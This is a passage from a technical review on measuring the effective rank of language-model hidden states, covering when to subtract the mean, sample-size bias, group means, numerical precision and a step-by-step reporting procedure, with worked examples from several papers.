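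They fitted a regression on 80 per cent of the words and tested it on pairs of the remaining words. Centring raised R², the share of variance explained, from 0.493 to 0.569 with the three baseline predictors alone, and from 0.503 to 0.587 with the word associations included. The gain from adding the multiple-choice task grew from 0.004 to 0.022, so most of that task's small contribution appeared only after centring.

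These R² values show that centred similarities have more in common with independent measures of word meaning than raw similarities do, which is a good reason to prefer them for comparing words. They don't show that the regression recovered more of the same information, because raw and centred similarities are different quantities.

A third result comes from a task where the correct number of dimensions is known. In *The Rank the Task Demands*, Larson (2026) trained small models to combine operations such as the rotations of a cube. A model reads a sequence of up to eight operations and should output a matrix representing their combined effect. A cube rotation needs a 3 by 3 matrix, but the models output a 5 by 5 matrix. In the first version of the task, the correct output contains the rotation in one block and a fixed 2 by 2 identity matrix in another.

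Larson wanted to find the three informative dimensions from the outputs alone. Every correct output Z is a 5 by 5 orthogonal matrix, so ZZᵀ is the identity. Its average over many sequences is also the identity, which makes all five dimensions look equally important. The rotation block of Z averages to zero over all the rotations, while the constant block stays the same, so subtracting the average matrix before computing the products removes the constant block and leaves exactly three dimensions.

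On data from a perfect synthetic model, the test scored 0.705 without centring and 0.9996 with it. This shows that the uncentred calculation can fail even when the model is perfect. Larson built this task with a constant block that carries no information, which especially favours centring.

The same constant block affected another of Larson's experiments, which limited the rank of the output matrix during training. Fitting the block reduces the error on every sequence, so the models used two of their available dimensions for it and had only the rest for the rotations. Larson had to replace the block with zeros to test how many dimensions the rotations need. A constant part can therefore use up capacity without distinguishing any inputs, and a centred rank would not count that capacity.

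### Attention heads that share their keys

Centring can also change how architectures compare. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied the attention heads in a layer are. Each head has a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, and the product QKᵀ determines how strongly each token attends to others. The paper treated each head's product as one row of a matrix, rescaled to unit length, and computed the eigenvalue entropy rank as a percentage of the number of heads.

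The table shows their results for models with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer. Centring 18 rows leaves at most 17 dimensions, so the centred rank can be at most 94.4 per cent of 18. The last column therefore shows the centred rank divided by 17.

| Attention design | Uncentred, out of 18 | Centred, out of 18 | Centred, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: separate keys for each head | 98.9% | 94.0% | 99.5% |
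| Low-rank key-value: shared keys with small changes for each head | 98.3% | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| Grouped-query: groups of heads share keys | 95.4% | 91.7% | 97.1% |
| Multi-latent: keys come from a compressed vector | 92.7% | 91.6% | 97.0% |
| Multi-query: all heads share the same keys | 86.2% | 91.0% | 96.4% |

O'Neill and colleagues emphasise that multi-query attention is the only design whose percentage rises after centring. They infer that sharing keys gives the heads a strong common direction, and that the heads compensate by learning more varied queries, an effect they call "query compensation".

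Dividing by 17 makes every design rise, which removes most of the contrast in direction. Multi-query attention still rises by far the most, about 10 percentage points, so its heads do have an unusually large common part. If that part is perpendicular to the differences between heads, the change in rank implies a mean share of about 0.2, compared with 1/18, or about 0.06, for 18 perpendicular heads of equal length.

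The evidence for compensation is weaker. If all the heads share K, the average of their products is the average query matrix times Kᵀ. That average is zero unless the query matrices have something in common, so shared keys alone can't produce the common direction. The heads of multi-query attention are also still the least varied after centring. To show compensation, one would need evidence that their query matrices differ more than those of standard attention, for example from a direct comparison.

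### When the origin has a meaning

Moving the origin to the average input is harmless if the origin is arbitrary, but a network's later layers receive the full hidden state, including its mean. A layer with weight matrix W computes

Wx = Wμ + W(x − μ).

The term Wμ is the same for every input, but it can still determine which units are active after the next activation function, and it can supply a default prediction of common words. Someone who asks what a layer receives, or how much capacity its input takes up, should therefore keep the mean.

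Compression is a practical example. Suppose an engineer replaces x by its projection onto k centred directions, the columns of V, and adds back the mean. The layer's output becomes

WVVᵀx + W(I − VVᵀ)μ.

The second term is a constant vector that the compressed layer has to add. If the layer has no bias term and the engineer can't add one, the centred rank describes a compression that the layer can't implement, so the uncentred rank is the relevant one.

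The origin also has a clear meaning when the rows are differences between paired hidden states, because a row of zeros means no difference. Researchers often average such differences over pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a polite and a rude version of the same request. They add the resulting steering vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour.

Suppose one pair has the states (10, 3) and (10, 1), and another has (11, 1) and (11, −1). Both differences are (0, 2), so the steering vector is (0, 2). The large shared value in the first coordinate has already cancelled, since

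(μ + a) − (μ + b) = a − b.

Subtracting the dataset's mean from all four states first would not change the two differences. But centring the differences themselves would turn both into (0, 0) and remove the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

Subtraction cancels only what both members of a pair share. If all the polite prompts are longer than the rude ones, the average difference will include the effect of length, and neither way of centring will separate the effect of length from that of politeness.

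In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent model with a 192-dimensional hidden state to predict the motion of two colliding objects. In 1,024 cases, they changed one component of one object's velocity and recorded how the hidden state changed. They then computed the SVD of these changes without centring them.

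Next, they tested how many of the top singular directions are needed to steer the model. For each new case, they added a single correction within those directions and let the model predict the next 12 steps by itself. Corrections with 1 or 2 directions failed their criteria. The smallest number that passed was 4, though they did not test 3. The procedure also met the criteria on two of three newly trained models.

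Four velocity components can change, two for each object. If the hidden state responded to each change in a fixed direction and in proportion to its size, the differences would span at most four directions, which fits this result. Centring would alter little if increases and decreases in velocity were equally common, because their effects would average to about zero. If every change were an increase, centring would remove part of the response.

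Liu and Chen caution that four is not the model's intrinsic dimension. Four directions are enough to start the new trajectory but not to describe it, because the effect of a correction quickly spreads into the rest of the hidden state.

### A score that falls as the signal grows

Anglade and colleagues argue against centring for a different purpose, which is to measure how prominent each of 12 narratives is in a collection of news articles. They embed a short description of each narrative and replace the 12 embeddings with the closest set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors. An article's score for a narrative is its dot product with the corresponding vector.

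Their main requirement is that an article with more of a narrative should never get a lower score. They model an article as the unit vector sin θ · v + cos θ · m, where v is the narrative's own direction and m is the background that all texts share. If one subtracts 0.9m and rescales the result to unit length, its cosine similarity to v is

sin θ/√(sin²θ + (cos θ − 0.9)²).

This score rises to 1 at an angle of 25.8° and then falls to 0.74 at 90°, where the article contains only the narrative.

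The fall comes from rescaling, not from centring. Since v is perpendicular to m, subtracting 0.9m without rescaling leaves the dot product with v at sin θ, which rises until θ reaches 90°. Real articles contain material unrelated to either direction, which makes the reversal less of a problem. If such material accounts for 16 per cent of each article's energy, the rescaled score rises until the article's original similarity to v reaches 0.70, compared with 0.44 when there is no such material.

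Anglade and colleagues give two further reasons not to centre the narrative vectors. First, subtracting the average of the 12 vectors would leave them in an 11-dimensional space, which can't contain 12 perpendicular vectors. Second, comparing two narratives means subtracting one score from the other, which cancels the remaining background. In their model, that background adds about 0.26 to every score.

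The background doesn't cancel in the paper's measure of how often two narratives occur together, which multiplies the scores. The average of this measure fell from 0.809 with the raw vectors to 0.071 with the perpendicular ones. By the paper's formula, the background alone would produce about 0.071, so the average contains almost no information about how often narratives occur together. The experiments compare the perpendicular vectors with raw ones, not centred ones, so the paper's case against centring is mathematical. That case is convincing for relative scores but not for absolute ones.

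### All-but-the-Top and the risk of deleting signal

Mu and Viswanath's method for word embeddings, All-but-the-Top, goes further than centring. It subtracts the mean and then removes each vector's components along the D directions with the most remaining variance. With x₀ = x − μ, the result is

x′ = x₀ − (u₁·x₀)u₁ − … − (u_D·x₀)u_D.

As a rule of thumb, they suggest removing about one direction for every 100 coordinates.

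All-but-the-Top raises the effective rank even though it deletes information. If the centred singular values are 10, 3, 1, 1 and 1, removing the first direction lowers the exact rank from 5 to 4 but raises the participation ratio from 1.24 to 1.71 and the eigenvalue entropy rank from 1.54 to 2.31. A higher effective rank after All-but-the-Top is therefore not evidence of a richer representation.

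The deleted directions are also the ones along which the inputs differ most. In Mu and Viswanath's embeddings, they reflected word frequency, which is mostly a nuisance when comparing word meanings but helps a model predict the next word. Better scores on similarity tests therefore don't justify removing the same directions before studying how a language model works.

Centring alone can also remove much of a signal's energy if the dataset is unbalanced. About 75 per cent of the 2017 news articles that Anglade and colleagues used were about politics. Suppose political articles have a value of 1 along some direction and the others have 0. The mean is then 0.75, so centring changes the values to 0.25 and −0.75. The groups still differ by 1, so a classifier can separate them as easily as before. But the average energy along that direction falls from 0.75 to 0.19, so politics contributes much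 less to the spectrum.

If every article were political, centring would remove the political direction completely. Similarly, if an analyst collected only prompts that a model refuses to answer, subtracting their mean would remove whatever part of the hidden state all the refusals share.

### Choosing a convention

Subtracting the mean is appropriate if adding the same vector to every row of the matrix should make no difference to the answer. Otherwise, the mean should be kept.

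| Use | Mean | Effect of adding one vector to every row |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the directions along which inputs differ | Subtract | None, because all differences stay the same |
| Judging how similar two inputs are | Subtract, using a broad dataset | None, because all distances stay the same |
| Compressing the input to a layer that can add a constant | Subtract and store | The stored constant absorbs it |
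| Compressing the input to a layer that can't add a constant | Keep | The layer has to reproduce a different vector |
| Measuring an intervention from paired differences | Keep | The measured effect changes |

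## Sample size, group means and a procedure for measuring rank

An analyst who centres the data must also choose which mean to subtract and how many rows to collect. With too few rows, every formula tends to give a lower rank than it would with a large sample. If the inputs come from more than one group, such as two languages, subtracting the overall mean leaves the difference between the group means, which can dominate the centred spectrum much as a shared mean dominates the uncentred one.

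### Too few rows

Suppose hidden states have d independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance 1. With unlimited data, the participation ratio is d. With n rows, the diagonal of XXᵀ holds the squared row lengths, each about d. The other entries are dot products of independent rows, which average zero but have squares that average d. The eigenvalues therefore add up to about nd and their squares to about nd² + n²d, so

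participation ratio ≈ (nd)²/(nd² + n²d) = nd/(n + d).

For d = 1,000, this is about 204 from 256 rows and 500 from 1,000 rows. The next table gives approximate values for the other measures, all of which would be 1,000 with unlimited data.

| Rows | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Eigenvalue entropy rank | Singular-value entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 113 | 204 | 225 | 247 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 607 | 805 |
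| 4,000 | 444 | 800 | 882 | 966 |
| 10,000 | 577 | 909 | 951 | 987 |
| 100,000 | 826 | 990 | 995 | 999 |

The eigenvalue entropy column uses a result from quantum mechanics. Page's *Average Entropy of a Subsystem* showed that the average entropy of such a random spectrum is about ln m − m/(2N), where m is the smaller side of the matrix and N the larger. *The moments and asymptotic spectral distribution of the Grassmannian ensemble* (2026) derives the same limit from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of unstructured random data. The stable rank recovers most slowly because it depends on the largest eigenvalue alone. Even with 100,000 rows, chance makes that eigenvalue 21 per cent larger than the average eigenvalue.

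Real hidden states usually have a few strong directions, and then fewer rows are enough. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive the approximate rule

1/measured ≈ 1/true + 1/n

for the participation ratio, when the matrix includes every coordinate. A true value of 100 would come out as 83 from 483 rows and as 32 from 48 rows. To get within 10 per cent of the true value, one needs about nine times as many rows as the true participation ratio, however many coordinates there are.

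The rule assumes independent rows of similar length. If the lengths differ, n is replaced by the effective number of rows, which is the participation ratio of the squared lengths, (Σ‖xᵢ‖²)²/Σ‖xᵢ‖⁴. For example, 10,000 rows count as 1,000 if a tenth of them are equally long and the rest have negligible length. Tokens from the same text also resemble one another, so the roughly 31,000 tokens that Wang took from 256 sequences carry less information than 31,000 independent rows.

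The entropy ranks need more rows, because they also depend on the many directions with small singular values. The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, equals the eigenvalue entropy rank when computed from the cosine similarities of uncentred rows. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) show in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* that the number of rows needed to estimate this score grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. On image embeddings with 768 coordinates, the score had almost settled at 5,000 rows.

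Ospanov and Farnia also prove that the participation ratio of length-normalised rows converges regardless of the number of coordinates, but the guarantee is weak for high ranks. For 10,000 rows at 95 per cent confidence, their theorem bounds the error in the vector of energy shares at a Euclidean distance of 0.11. The Euclidean length of that vector is one over the square root of the participation ratio. For a participation ratio of 100, the length is 0.1, which is smaller than the permitted error.

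Sample size can also distort comparisons between models. For unstructured data in batches of 2,000 tokens, a model with 4,000 coordinates has exactly half the rank per coordinate of a model with 1,000. Szatkowski and colleagues found that rank per coordinate fell as models grew, but they computed it one batch at a time. Part of that fall could come from the batch size unless each batch had many more tokens than coordinates.

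### Corrections and what they assume

The bias in the participation ratio comes from pairing each row with itself. Without centring, the ratio is the average of ‖xᵢ‖²‖xⱼ‖² over all pairs of rows, divided by the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over the same pairs. Each pair with i = j contributes a term ‖xᵢ‖⁴ to the average in the denominator. In the unstructured example, this term is about d², while the terms with i ≠ j average d.

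Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over pairs of different rows. In that example the corrected ratio is about d²/d = d, so it can recover a rank of about 1,000 from 256 rows. Their centred version also uses products of three and four different rows, so that no row contributes to the mean subtracted from it. The numerator and denominator are unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias. They argue that earlier corrections rely on stronger assumptions about the data and leave both the numerator and the denominator biased.

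They also offer a correction for columns, meant for brain recordings that capture only some of the neurons. It adds one over the number of columns to the rule and treats the coordinates as a random sample from an infinite population. An analyst of language models normally has every coordinate, so the row correction is appropriate. The choice hardly matters when the rank is far below the width. On the unstructured data, though, the column correction would remove the last term in the denominator and make the estimate extremely large.

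Chun and colleagues tested their method on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates. They took the last token of each of 483 sentences, computed the centred participation ratio separately for nine languages and averaged the results. When they used only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary formula gave a value that was much too low, while the row-corrected formula stayed close to its value for the full set. The ordinary formula's values still had the same overall shape across layers, rising towards the middle and then falling.

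The correction assumes that rows are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. Averaging only over combinations of tokens from different texts would fix this if the texts are independent of each other.

Energy-threshold ranks have no equally simple correction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports k95 values of about 96 to 107 for the covariance of gradients in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using only 200 text prefixes per model. The top 128 directions failed a split-half check, which compares the directions from one half of the data with those from the other. The paper therefore treats the k95 values as descriptions of the sample, not as estimates for the model. For their 512-coordinate networks, Truong and Phan similarly label runs with 100 and 500 rows as stress tests and base their main results on 1,000 or 5,000 rows.

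### Which mean to subtract

Suppose a fraction w₁ of the rows comes from one language and w₂ from another, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂. After subtraction of the overall mean, the covariance matrix is

C = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₁w₂(μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ.

The first two terms together are the within-group covariance. The last term is the between-group covariance, which has rank one and affects the centred spectrum in the same way that the mean affects the uncentred spectrum. With G groups, the between-group covariance has rank at most G − 1.

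For example, suppose the two languages have equal numbers of rows, each has variance 1 in all 1,000 directions, and their means are 60 apart. The between-group term then adds 60²/4 = 900 to the variance in the direction that separates the means. Suppose also that the overall mean is perpendicular to that direction and has a squared length of 17,100, which makes the mean share 0.9.

| Subtracted from each row | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Eigenvalue entropy rank |
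|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.13 |
| Overall mean | 2.11 | 4.44 | 75 |
| Mean of the row's own language | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three rows of the table describe the same hidden states. A participation ratio of 4.44 is correct if the difference between languages counts as variation, but it would be misleading as a measure of how many directions the model uses within either language. Mixing two prompt templates, or questions and answers, can produce the same pattern.

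The middle row also depends on the mix of languages. If 90 per cent of the rows are in one language, the between-group term falls from 900 to 0.09 × 3,600 = 324 and the participation ratio rises from 4.44 to 16.4, even though nothing about either language has changed. Two datasets with different mixes can therefore give different centred ranks for the same model.

With unequal groups, the overall mean can also be either the average of all rows or the average of the group means. In the 90:10 example, the average of the group means lies halfway between the languages. Every row's language mean is 30 units from that point, so subtracting that point restores the variance of 900 and the participation ratio of 4.44. Truong and Phan compared the two conventions on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and found differences of only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent in the measures they used. Classes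 of nearly equal size would explain such a small difference.

Subtracting the group mean from m rows removes about 1/m of their variance, so the loss is larger when groups are small. With one group per prompt and 20 tokens per prompt, the loss is about 5 per cent. This subtraction also removes average differences between prompts, which the analyst may want to study.

### Ranks at different levels do not add up

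*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* measures rank at three levels. Fifteen language models each wrote 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics, and an embedding model turned every answer into a vector of length 1. The next table shows the results averaged over topics. The between-model variance is the pooled variance minus the within-model variance.

| Level | Rows | Total variance | Eigenvalue entropy rank | Participation ratio |
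|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one model, averaged over models | 50 | 0.191 | 17.4 | 9.3 |
| Between the averages of the 15 models | 15 | 0.150 | 6.47 | 4.59 |
| All answers pooled | 750 | 0.341 | 43.7 | 13.8 |

The variances add up exactly, but the pooled entropy rank of 43.7 is far above the sum of 17.4 and 6.47. This can happen when different models vary in different directions, so that the pool contains directions that no single model uses much. In the two-language example, pooling instead lowers the rank from 1,000 to 75 because it adds one strong direction.

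Sample size accounts for part of the difference between levels. Under the rule of Chun and colleagues, one model's participation ratio of 9.3 from 50 rows corresponds to about 11.4 with unlimited rows, and the pool's 13.8 from 750 rows corresponds to about 14.1. This correction reduces the gap between them from 4.5 to roughly 2.6.

Total variance should be reported with the rank, because a high rank doesn't mean that the rows are far apart. In the same data, "time" had the least within-model variance of the 12 topics but the highest within-model participation ratio. Most answers compared time to a river, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

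Because the vectors have length 1, the mean share equals 1 minus the total variance. The mean share is 0.66 for the pool and averages 0.81 within a model. The pool's uncentred participation ratio is therefore at most about 2.3, compared with 13.8 with centring.

### Batches, tokens and sequence averages

Computing a rank for each batch and averaging is the same as measuring within groups, with batches as the groups. In the unstructured example, each batch of 256 rows gives a rank of about 204, and averaging over a thousand batches still gives about 204. Pooling the batches gives a rank of nearly 1,000 and needs little memory, since the analyst keeps only a running mean and one d by d matrix.

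The averaging method also affects the result. Wei and colleagues average the entropies and then take the exponential, which never gives more than the average of the effective ranks. For two batches with effective ranks of 10 and 1,000, their method gives 100, while averaging the ranks directly gives 505.

Using one averaged row per sequence instead of one row per token changes both the sample size and the mean share. Wang's 256 sequences would give 256 averaged rows, fewer than the model's 1,024 coordinates. Averaging also reduces differences between tokens within a sequence but keeps the shared mean. Suppose the mean accounts for 50 per cent of the token energy, differences between sequences for 5 per cent, and independent variation within sequences for 45 per cent. Averaging 100 tokens per sequence reduces the within-sequence part to 0.45 per cent of the original energy, so the mean share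 rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

Some papers measure rank over token positions instead of hidden coordinates. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) computes the eigenvalue entropy rank of a covariance matrix with one row and one column for each position, so the rank cannot exceed the number of positions. For a single uncentred prompt, measuring over positions or coordinates would give the same rank, because XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same non-zero eigenvalues. After centring, the two ranks can differ. Chun and colleagues distinguish "task dimensionality", measured after subtracting each coordinate's mean over inputs (column centring), from "neuron dimensionality", measured after subtracting each input's mean over coordinates.

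### The final normalisation and numerical precision

Wang found that the widely used *transformers* library puts Qwen3 states from before and after the final normalisation in one list, so a plot of rank by layer can show a jump at the end that the last block did not cause. Per-token normalisation can't undo RMSNorm's learned scale, which stretches some coordinates more than others.

A large mean also causes rounding errors. The formula C = M − μμᵀ is mathematically exact, but when the mean is large it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 3,000 and a variance of 1. Its second moment is 9,000,001, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 1 apart, so the computed variance could easily come out as 0 or 2. Such errors can produce negative eigenvalues, for which the entropy formulas are undefined.

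Two simple remedies are to compute the mean first and subtract it before multiplying, or to use Welford's method, which updates the mean and the squared deviations together as rows arrive. Wang used Welford's method with 64-bit numbers. Neither remedy recovers detail already lost in the model's own arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers near 3,000 are 16 apart. If values have a mean near 3,000 and a standard deviation of 1, rounding removes most of their variation before the analysis starts.

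### A procedure for measuring effective rank

1. **Collect the rows.** Decide whether a row is a token or a sequence, and take many texts instead of many tokens from a few. Aim for at least ten times as many rows as coordinates. Record each row's text, position and group.
2. **Compute the mean share s.** Do this for the whole matrix and for each group. The uncentred stable rank can't exceed 1/s.
3. **Inspect the top left singular vector.** Compute it for both the uncentred and the centred matrix. Check whether its entries are similar for all rows, concentrated in a few rows or split by group. The effective number of rows, 1/Σu₁ᵢ⁴, summarises the concentration.
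4. **Compute the rank with and without centring.** Use at least one measure that responds to the largest directions, such as the participation ratio, and one that responds to small ones, such as the singular-value entropy rank. If there are known groups, repeat the calculation with each group's own mean subtracted.
5. **Repeat without first tokens, and again with normalised rows.** Drop or normalise rows before computing the mean, since a few huge tokens can survive centring.
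6. **Check the sample size and a shuffled baseline.** Repeat the measurement with half the texts. Then shuffle each column of the matrix independently and recompute the centred rank. Shuffling keeps every coordinate's mean and variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. It leaves s exactly the same, so comparing uncentred ranks with the baseline says little about correlations.
7. **Report the settings.** Another researcher needs the following to reproduce the number:
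   - the model, the layer, and whether the states come before or after a normalisation step;
   - what a row represents, and the numbers of rows, texts and coordinates;
   - the tokens dropped, any rescaling of rows, and whether it came before centring;
   - which mean was subtracted, and the value of s;
   - the formula, including whether it uses σᵢ or σᵢ²;
   - whether the result comes from pooled rows or an average over batches;
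   - the numerical precision and any correction for sample size.

The next table lists common patterns and their most likely causes.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Uncentred rank near 1, centred rank high, entries of the uncentred u₁ all similar | A shared mean |
| Both ranks near 1, u₁ concentrated in a few rows, rank much higher after normalising rows | A few huge tokens |
| Centred rank low, rank high after subtracting group means, centred u₁ split by group | A gap between groups |
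| Rank rises steadily as texts are added | Too few independent rows |
| Centred rank low and close to the shuffled baseline | A few coordinates with very high variance, or too few rows |
| Centred rank well below the baseline and stable under every check | Correlated coordinates that vary along few directions |

One cause can hide another, as tokens with huge activations hid the shared mean in Wang's middle-layer data. It is therefore best to deal with long rows first, then recompute s, and then compare the overall mean with the group means.
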